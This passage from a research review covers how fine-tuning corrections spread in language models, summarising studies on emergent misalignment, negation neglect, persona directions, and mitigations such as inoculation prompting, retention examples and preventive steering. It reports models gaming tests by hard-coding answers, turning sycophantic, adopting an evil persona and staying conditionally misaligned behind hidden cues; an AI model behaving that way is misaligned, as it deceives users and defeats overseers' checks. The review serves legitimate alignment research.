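The right-leaning model became more extreme by about the same amount on both sets. So some of the change looks like a greater tendency to take extreme positions of any kind, which is closer to what Terry saw than to a coherent ideology.

Tone affected the results even when the facts stayed the same. One dataset kept accurate food-safety advice but rewrote it in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The model trained on it pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the original. In the economics experiments, rewriting the answers in ordinary chatbot style weakened the shift. When an overseer corrects facts through examples, the model may also learn from the examples' tone.

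Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The answers shifted in the same direction, but by much less. This fits the inference account, since the model already associated those answers with a kind of speaker. Developers can also use such prompts to preview, with little compute, how fine-tuning on a dataset might change a model.

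### When a correction teaches the error

Fine-tuning a model on documents that label a claim as false can still lead it to believe the claim. In 2026, Mayne and others had language models write thousands of documents around six absurd claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, training on these documents raised one model's average rate of belief from 2.5% to 92.4%. When the researchers added notices saying that the claims were entirely false, belief still averaged 88.6% after training, and repeating the notices many times did not stop the model from believing the claims. The researchers call this effect negation neglect.

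Specific corrections worked better. When the documents also stated the truth, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, belief in the false claims fell to 39.9%. That is less than half the rate with notices alone, but still far above the model's starting rate.

*Believe It or Not* found that a model could absorb claims from documents that labelled them as false. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) later described the same problem with documents marked as fictional, and proposed a module that edits the gradients during training.

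A likely reason is that the model is trained to predict each document, and the words "Sheeran won" are part of the document whether or not a notice comes first. The training never rewards the model for answering that Sheeran didn't win the race. A specific correction at least gives the model another name to predict. The clinic's manager would probably get better results from examples that say "17:00" than from old notices stamped "wrong".

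Warnings around bad behaviour can fail in the same way. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on vulnerable code presented in different ways and measured how often it wrote vulnerable code on new tasks.

| Training data | Vulnerable outputs |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% |
| The same kind of code, marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
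| A description of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant. However, every figure in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each may come from only 30 outputs. If so, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings, and the 10.0% for secure code could be due to chance.

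Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning text. It had learned the label and the code as a single pattern, so a programmer would at least see "DO NOT USE" above the flawed function. A description without code was much safer than a code example with a warning, although it may still have doubled the rate of flawed outputs.

These results seem to conflict with the security-course control, where context mattered. They may both hold if context changes what a model infers about the speaker but doesn't stop it from learning the content. The teacher's request makes it reasonable for a good assistant to write vulnerable code, whereas with a warning the assistant is still writing something it shouldn't. Consistent with this, Mayne and others found similar rates of misalignment whether the training documents encouraged deception and power-seeking or showed the same behaviour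 and told the model to avoid it.

Unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular skill, piece of knowledge or habit, can also have unintended effects. It is a correction that supplies no right answer. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Erum Mushtaq and others, 2026) extends research on emergent misalignment to this kind of training.

### Testing the persona account

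The best-developed form of the inference account involves personas, which are characters or types of speaker that a language model represents and can act as. On this account, narrow training strengthens a persona that the model had already learned from its original training text, and that persona then affects everything the model writes.

OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. A reasoning model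 that had learned to give bad answers sometimes wrote that it had a "bad boy persona".

Those interventions came after the persona had formed, or without any fine-tuning at all. Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on the persona. First, he had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the network's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, he found four main directions of difference in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model represents recklessness in medicine and in programming in partly the same way.

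Such a set of directions is called a subspace, and removing it is simple. If the network's state is (3, 4) and the persona direction is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 4). With the directions as the columns of a matrix U, the general formula is

new state = old state − UUᵀ × old state

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with the subspace removed, and compared several related interventions.

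| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from internal activity during fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace instead | 27.5% |
| Remove the persona subspace from the weight gradients | 26.7% → 26.6% |
| Remove it from internal activity only after fine-tuning | About a third fewer |
| Add it to the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.0% → 45.4% at the highest usable strength |

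The first and last rows are strong evidence that this subspace can carry broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that the broad misalignment is separate from learning the narrow task. When Nadaf removed the subspace, the model also stopped learning the intended bad advice, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model learning harmless material under the same restriction kept a perfect score, so the intervention did not stop learning altogether. Perhaps giving reckless medical advice is already an instance of the reckless persona, so a model cannot learn one without the other.

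The result for gradients may arise because a direction in a network's activity doesn't correspond to one direction in its weights. Fine-tuning acts only through the weights, but it can reach the same activity through different weight changes. Nadaf found that weight edits based on a simple translation from activity to weights missed the relevant changes almost entirely. The two experiments trained different parts of the network, so each can be compared only with its own control.

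He also tested a prediction that distinguishes the inference account from simple accumulation. Bad advice across medicine, finance, sport and code should be stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount of bad advice in one field. With the total amount of text fixed, spreading it over four fields pushed the model further towards misaligned answers, but only by about a tenth of the total effect, and the rate of misaligned answers didn't reliably rise.

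Anthropic mentions this possibility in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants its model to behave. It is concerned that training on a narrow rule may teach the model a broad view of itself. The clinic's manager, for example, might want the assistant to recommend a doctor whenever a patient mentions pain. If the training examples included someone with a sore thumb from opening the clinic's front door, the assistant could learn that it cares more about avoiding blame than about being useful. That belief is not part of the rule, and checking whether the assistant follows the rule would not reveal it.

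### Distance, format and erosion

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona makes the effect sound more general than it is. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 new prompts were to the training data. The further a prompt was from the average training example, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

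That figure is for the network layer that worked best and for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. The scores also came from a language model whose judgements correlated at only about 0.6 with a human's. Still, the original models showed almost no such pattern, so the fine-tuning must have caused it.

Misalignment depended on the format of the training data as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This is hard to explain if the model's behavior depends only on what the examples imply about their author's character.

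They also found that different datasets don't always produce misalignment through the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. Nadaf found very similar directions in three fine-tuned models, but all three had learned from bad advice, so the two results are compatible.

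Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the fine-tuned models but showed no consistent pattern in the instructed models, where the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. This is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but fine-tuned models could still be adopting a persona more strongly in contexts that resemble their training.

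Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that similarity plays a role. When the original model processed training and test prompts in similar ways, fine-tuning also shifted its activity on them in similar ways. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Graham and colleagues cite related work by Anna Soligo and others, which found that models reach the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

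Another proposal, made in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, so bad behaviour returns without the model learning anything new. OpenAI's results partly fit this proposal, because emergent misalignment was stronger in a model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. But it also appeared in models with no safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. Erosion also does little to explain why training on bird names made a model act like someone from the 19th century, since safety training doesn't suppress that behaviour.

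### Can developers predict the spread?

If spread depends on measurable features of the data and the original model, developers might be able to predict it. The most accurate method so far needs some training first. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other subjects. The two rates follow an approximate straight line after a transformation:

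Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other subject about 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the rate in the other subject would be about 34%.

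For a given pair of subjects, much the same line fitted different models, learning rates and lengths of training. Changing these settings mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening the lesson. Updating only the later layers, however, flattened the line for unsafe answers. Predictions for a model left out of the fit explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. A developer can use the line only after training the model and testing it in the original subject.

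In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects before training. They trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. If a model acted on a second value in 60% of cases before training and 80% after, the score was 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100%.

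Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value had a correlation of 0.45, about half the highest that any such similarity measure could have reached. An overseer who sees no connection between two written rules therefore has little reason to expect that training on one will leave the other unchanged.

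*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given bad behaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of behaviour. The test cases used both models and datasets that the forecasters had not seen in training. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly. Given one case where the behaviour increased and one where it didn't, they assigned a higher probability to the first case between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

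Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into parts. One language model reads a sample of the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. Another scores how strongly the data pushes towards the behaviour being predicted and towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often the behaviour usually increases and how often the original model already shows it. This method ranked such pairs correctly 80% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every case a 22% chance, the share of cases in which the behaviour increased.

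The formula relies almost entirely on the score for bad behaviour in general, so it is better at recognising a corrupting dataset than at predicting which beliefs the dataset will change. Chen and colleagues also measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to filter real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. They did not test small factual corrections. If a developer fine-tuned the clinic's assistant on the new closing time, the formula would probably forecast no problem, but the assistant could still tell patients that the pharmacy closes at 17:00.

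## Training methods that keep a correction narrow

Developers can limit the side effects of fine-tuning by changing the loss, the training examples, the prompts or the network's internal activity during training. Several of these methods stop a correction from spreading too far, but there is much less evidence that they let it spread as far as it should.

### Penalties for moving the weights

A network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights start at 0, is small enough to work through by hand. The input (1, 1) stands for the question of when the clinic closes, (0, 1) for when the pharmacy closes, and (1, 0) for whether the 17:30 slot still exists. An output of 0 means the old answer is unchanged, and 1 means it has changed completely. After the manager's correction, the output should be 1 for the clinic and the slot, and 0 for the pharmacy.

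If the developer trains only on the clinic question, any weights that add up to 1 will fit. The smallest change is (0.5, 0.5), which is also where gradient descent ends up from this starting point. It moves the pharmacy's answer by 0.5. To reduce this, the developer could add a penalty for the squared distance from the old weights, and minimise

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 2(w₁² + w₂²)

The answer is now (0.25, 0.25), which halves the unwanted change but also halves the correction. Adding a training example that keeps the pharmacy's answer at 0 works much better:

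| Training | Weights | Clinic (should be 1) | Pharmacy (should be 0) | 17:30 slot (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic question only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the distance penalty | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With the pharmacy's old answer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the slot's old answer | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer protects the wrong belief. The network still learns the closing time, but it keeps offering the 17:30 slot and gets the pharmacy wrong.

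Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and others introduced in 2017, is a more selective penalty. It charges more for changing weights that matter to old tasks:

loss on the correction + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If the pharmacy question is the only old task, its answer depends only on w₂, so the penalty doesn't restrict w₁ and training reaches (1, 0). The developer needs inputs from the old tasks to estimate F, and has to store each weight's importance and old value.

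Scoring each weight separately can also restrict harmless changes. Suppose the old task is the input (1, −1), whose output should stay at 0. The weights (0.5, 0.5) keep it at 0 and fit the correction exactly. But each weight affects the old task's output on its own, so the penalty weakens the correction for no benefit. AlphaEdit's projection avoids this problem because it protects directions, which can combine several weights.

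### Penalties for changing the outputs

Another option is to penalise changes in the network's outputs. The developer minimises the usual loss plus λ times the relative entropy between the new model's output probabilities and the old model's. This requires one extra run of the old model on each example. Developers who fine-tune only a small set of added weights can switch those off to recover the old model, so they don't need a second copy.

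*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that applies the penalty to the training examples themselves, so the penalty directly opposes the correction. The paper demonstrated the problem with algebra exercises in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exact answers to between 30% and 38% of the exercises on the three sets with swapped symbols. With the penalty, it scored 0% to 1%, about the same as before training.

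The same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because the penalty is larger when the new answer contradicts one the old model was confident about. Suppose "17:00" and "18:00" are the only possible answers. Raising the probability of "17:00" to 0.9 produces a relative entropy of 1.76 if the old model gave it 0.1, but only 0.37 if the old model gave it 0.5. If this explanation is right, the penalty is badly suited to corrections, because an overseer often corrects a model that was sure of the wrong answer.

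Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the network's internal activity at every fifth layer. At the strength they chose, the penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment.

### Retention examples

Retention examples are training examples whose answers should stay the same. They let the network change in any way that keeps those answers, which is why they worked well in the two-weight case. Using more examples takes more compute, and someone has to choose them.

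Kaczér and colleagues mixed general questions and harmless answers into datasets of bad advice. They compared a random selection with examples on which deliberately misaligned models did much worse than an aligned one. Each example's score was approximately

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model more likely to give incoherent answers to ordinary questions, so the researchers filtered them out. The misaligned models used for scoring were trained on subjects other than the one being defended, so developers can use the method without knowing the new dataset in advance, but they need to know what kind of side effect to look for. Protecting the pharmacy's hours would require a different selection of examples.

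Retention examples can have side effects of their own if they differ too much from the model's usual style. As Kaczér and colleagues added more randomly chosen examples, the model gave more incoherent answers. This didn't happen when the original model had written the answers to those examples.

The harder problem is deciding which answers to retain. If the clinic's developer collects the assistant's old answers automatically, they may include "Yes, 17:30 is available", and training on that answer would protect the belief that the correction should change. To avoid this, someone has to work out beforehand which answers the correction should change, and either leave them out of the retention examples or include updated versions.

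### Learning from the model's own answers

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, while supervised fine-tuning uses answers someone else chose. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that a model forgets less with the on-policy method because its outputs stay closer to those of the original model.

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives three replies to the question about closing time, and the developer rewards either reply that has the right time:

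| Reply | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training on curt replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18:00" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "17:00", politely | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "17:00", curtly | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 |

Ideally, reinforcement learning removes the wrong reply and scales up the others in proportion, which is the same as conditioning the old probabilities on the reply earning the reward. Of all the distributions whose replies always earn the reward, the resulting one has the smallest relative entropy from the old distribution. In this example, that relative entropy is 2.30, compared with 3.22 for supervised training on the curt replies. Both methods correct the time, but supervised training also teaches the assistant to be curt.

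Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest successful distribution under certain conditions, including a reward that is either 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible models. Real networks don't meet the second condition, so the experiments matter more. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, training dozens of versions with different settings. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

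They also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting, using a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was odd or even, and accepted any digit of the right parity as an answer, so the network could succeed in many ways. Relative entropy from the old model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, so that distance is a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten. One of the better of these measures weighted each change by its importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, relative entropy explained 71% of the variation.

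Reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on rather than the algorithm. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest possible set of correct labels for the digit task, supervised training on those labels caused even less. A developer could probably get part of this benefit by giving the assistant the new closing time in a prompt, then fine-tuning it on the correct replies it writes.

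Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. If "17:00" has a probability of 0.001, the developer needs about 1,000 attempts for each success, and the assistant is very unlikely to produce the clinic's new phone number by chance. The method also doesn't distinguish beliefs that should stay from those that should change. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the model's general abilities, but not whether it also learned the consequences of what it was taught. Rewarding an assistant only for giving the right closing time does little to teach it to cancel the 17:30 slot. Staying close to the original model also doesn't guarantee that side effects will be harmless. OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers.

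### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes training data teach a useful lesson together with an unwanted trait. For example, the clinic's only transcripts with the new closing time might come from a rude receptionist. Inoculation prompting is a way to train on such data without the trait becoming the model's default:

1. The developer identifies the unwanted trait, here rudeness.
2. The developer writes an instruction that asks for it, such as "Answer rudely", and checks that the original model responds to it.
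3. The developer adds the instruction to every training prompt and leaves the answers as they were.
4. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual.
5. The developer removes the instruction before patients use the assistant.

Without the instruction, the rude answers are evidence that the assistant is a rude person. The instruction gives the model another explanation, because a polite assistant following it would write them too. The instruction also leaves less for training to change. If the assistant would normally use a rude phrase with probability 0.02, but does so with probability 0.90 when asked, the gap that training has to close falls from 0.98 to 0.10. The assistant still assigns the new closing time a low probability, so it still has to learn it.

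Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it later often answered in Spanish but without capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half, the model later reliably answered in French.

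They also tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one that contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Instructions that didn't describe the unwanted trait failed, even when they were worded much like one that worked.

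A further experiment supports the idea that the instruction works through associations the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish, although the instruction doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and the reason is unclear.

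### Inoculating against reward hacking

Inoculation can also reduce reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the intended task. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Their training instructions told the model to write that kind of program. The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems properly than models trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more problems than the original model, even though every training example was a hack. They had presumably learned to write valid code from the examples without picking up the habit of hard-coding answers.

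The method also reduced toxic replies on a discussion forum, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The sycophancy result depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In four of the five cases they examined, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the original model ignored every instruction to hack, so there was nothing to compare. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with prompts meant to produce bad advice, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.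 The researchers generated ten new wordings and found that asking for a wicked adviser worked better.

Inoculation needs hardly any extra computing power, but it has drawbacks. The developer has to know about the trait in advance, and the protection may weaken as training continues. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to. It can also suppress part of what the developer wants the model to learn. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capitals less well, although this didn't happen in a smaller model.

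### Traits that return in the training context

A trait can disappear from ordinary tests but return when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this after mixing harmless data into the training set, after later training on harmless data, and after inoculation.

| Training | Ordinary test | Test resembling the training data |
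|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% misaligned | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% misaligned | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, inoculated against answers based on Hitler's life | At most 1% claimed to be Hitler in 7 of 10 runs | Nearly 100% |

For insecure code, the cue could be as simple as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The third row qualifies the earlier finding that a security-course framing prevents emergent misalignment. The framing still prevented it on ordinary questions, but not on questions with a teaching context. With the same framing, however, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even in that context.

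The two-weight network suggests why retention examples can hide a trait. This time, the first input is 1 for every question, and the second is 1 only when the question looks like code. Training on bad code alone fits (1, 1) to 1, which gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and some bad behaviour on every question. Adding harmless chat also fits (1, 0) to 0, which changes the weights to (0, 1). Ordinary questions then get good answers, but questions that look like code get bad ones, whatever their subject.

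After inoculation, it was harder to predict which cues would bring the persona back. In the last row of the table, the training instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some runs. But with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to the original brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as typical rates.

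Instructions that prevent misalignment more effectively during training may also trigger it more strongly afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that worked best were also the strongest triggers when he reused them after training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the training context. Comparing internal activity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparing the texts. Liu and colleagues found something similar when predicting how training on one value changes others. A developer could use this measure to choose test prompts, although the list of candidates may still omit a phrase that triggers the behaviour.

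Training a model on its own answers reduced leakage in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation instruction. When they repeated the instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited, but Qwen3-32B did not.

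### Steering during training

Preventive steering applies a similar idea to the network's internal activity. The developer has the original model answer questions once as an evil assistant and once as a helpful one. The average difference in activity is a vector, e, that represents the evil trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds it to the activity in one layer:

steered activity = activity + α × e

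After training, the developer stops adding the steering vector. If fitting the training data requires a trait strength of 1 and steering supplies 0.8, the weights only need to learn the remaining 0.2. If steering supplies 1.5, the weights may learn −0.5, which would make the model overcorrect once the steering stops. Calculating the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor for the models that Kaczér and colleagues used.

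The comparison covers steering, inoculation, penalties and retention examples. In the table below, bad advice in the trained subject is what training was meant to teach, so it stands in for the correction. A good method keeps the figure for that advice high and the other two low. The figures are averages over four datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
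|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Relative-entropy penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Random retention examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected retention examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

Selected retention examples worked best overall and required only 5% extra data. Steering and the relative-entropy penalty also prevented most of the spread, but the model learned much less of the lesson. For example, when the lesson was to give bad legal advice, steering reduced the rate of bad advice in law from 22.7% to 3.9%. Nadaf found the same problem when he removed a persona from the network's activity instead of adding one. Inoculation preserved the lesson but stopped only part of the spread. In a 32-billion-weight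 model, it stopped more of the spread but also interfered more with the lesson.

These results come from single runs, and the researchers developed the best-performing method themselves. They ran only ordinary tests for emergent misalignment, so some of the apparent success of retention examples may hold only under certain conditions. Performance on the trained subject shows whether a model learned the lesson, but nobody tested whether the model drew the right conclusions from it.

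Steering a model during reinforcement learning can prevent it from learning the task. On school mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. A model steered towards evil may produce too few good answers for training to reward, whereas in supervised training the data supplies the answers. With the inoculation instruction instead of steering, the model still reached 91%.

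### Strengthening the model's picture of itself

If narrow training can damage a model's sense of what kind of assistant it is, strengthening that sense might limit the damage. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models that had learned from harmful or odd data gave many conflicting answers and often named the wrong developer. In nearly every case, they also became little better than chance at recognising their own writing.

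The researchers then trained models to recognise their own writing. Each of 2,000 examples contained a news article and two summaries, and the model had to pick the summary it had written. Applied to GPT-4.1 after harmful training, this repair lowered average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, but training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well. In Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition was the weakest of the four repairs.

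Training a model to recognise its own writing stood out more when it came before the harmful training. GPT-4.1 prepared this way did better on all four measures of misalignment, while the other kinds of preparation improved some measures and worsened others. In Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct financial advice even made the model more misaligned after later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition training wasn't always the best preparation, but it never made misalignment much worse in any combination of model and dataset that the researchers tried.

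A second method mixes examples of the model describing itself into the fine-tuning data. It was tested only on GPT-4.1 trained to have unpopular artistic tastes, and it reduced misalignment more than inoculation or ordinary retention examples did. Combining it with inoculation worked even better, and reduced leakage under prompts that resembled the inoculation instruction. The model still learned the unusual tastes. However, the most effective mixture needed 50% more training data, and inoculation needs no extra data.

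Training a model on descriptions of itself also changes its beliefs about itself, which could produce new side beliefs. Tagade and colleagues found that training on self-descriptions from a misaligned model could pass on its misalignment. They also found that training a model on random labels for which summary was its own made later misalignment worse. A developer therefore has to check the self-descriptions as carefully as the correction. Even accurate self-descriptions would only help the clinic's assistant remain the same kind of assistant, since they contain nothing about the 17:30 slot.

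### Training on the reasons

A developer can also include the reason for an answer in the training data. The closest test so far comes from Dubiński and colleagues. Qwen3-32B wrote wrong trivia answers under an instruction that presented them as a game, and its reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these answers with and without the reasoning, then measured misaligned answers when they repeated the instruction:

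| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers from a model that did not reason first | 18.4% |
| Answers from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| The same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as an extended inoculation, because it gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer. But most of the improvement remained when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it. Including the reasoning accounts for a further fall from 6.3% to 3.1%. The effect was weaker when they trained Qwen3-32B.

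Unlike a penalty, a reason could help the model infer what else should change, as in the earlier example of the evening receptionist who had left. Synthetic documents already include such reasons to some extent. The trivia experiment measured only misalignment, so it doesn't show whether adding a reason to ordinary training examples would help a model make these inferences. The reason also has to be true. If the manager gave none and the developer made one up, the assistant could learn that a receptionist has left when she is still at the front desk.

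## Corrections given in conversation or stored in memory

An overseer can also correct a language model without changing its weights, by adding the correction to the text the model reads before it answers. If the clinic's manager writes "we close at 17:00" in a conversation, the weights that produced "18:00" stay the same, but the model computes each later answer from both the question and the context, which now includes her message. In the notation of *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), the probability of an answer y to a question x changes from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c), where c is the accumulated context.

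The advantage of this over editing an answer in the weights is that the assistant processes the correction and a request for a 17:30 appointment together, so it can work out the consequence at that point. But the correction works only while it is in the context, so it is lost when the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to process. A later message can also override it, and the model may apply it to questions it doesn't concern.

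### Tests based on the AGM postulates

*AGM-Bench* tests whether seven leading models follow the AGM postulates, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision, when they revise their beliefs in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted the new information and remained consistent, but they systematically violated inclusion, which forbids conclusions that the correction and the old beliefs don't support, and preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay unchanged. An assistant with these faults would accept the 17:00 closing time but might also drop the Saturday hours.

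After repeated revisions, models also kept information that had been retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. If the manager wrote "17:00" and then took it back, the assistant could keep the wrong time and lose the right phone number. Models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than standard chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

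### When to update, hold or ignore

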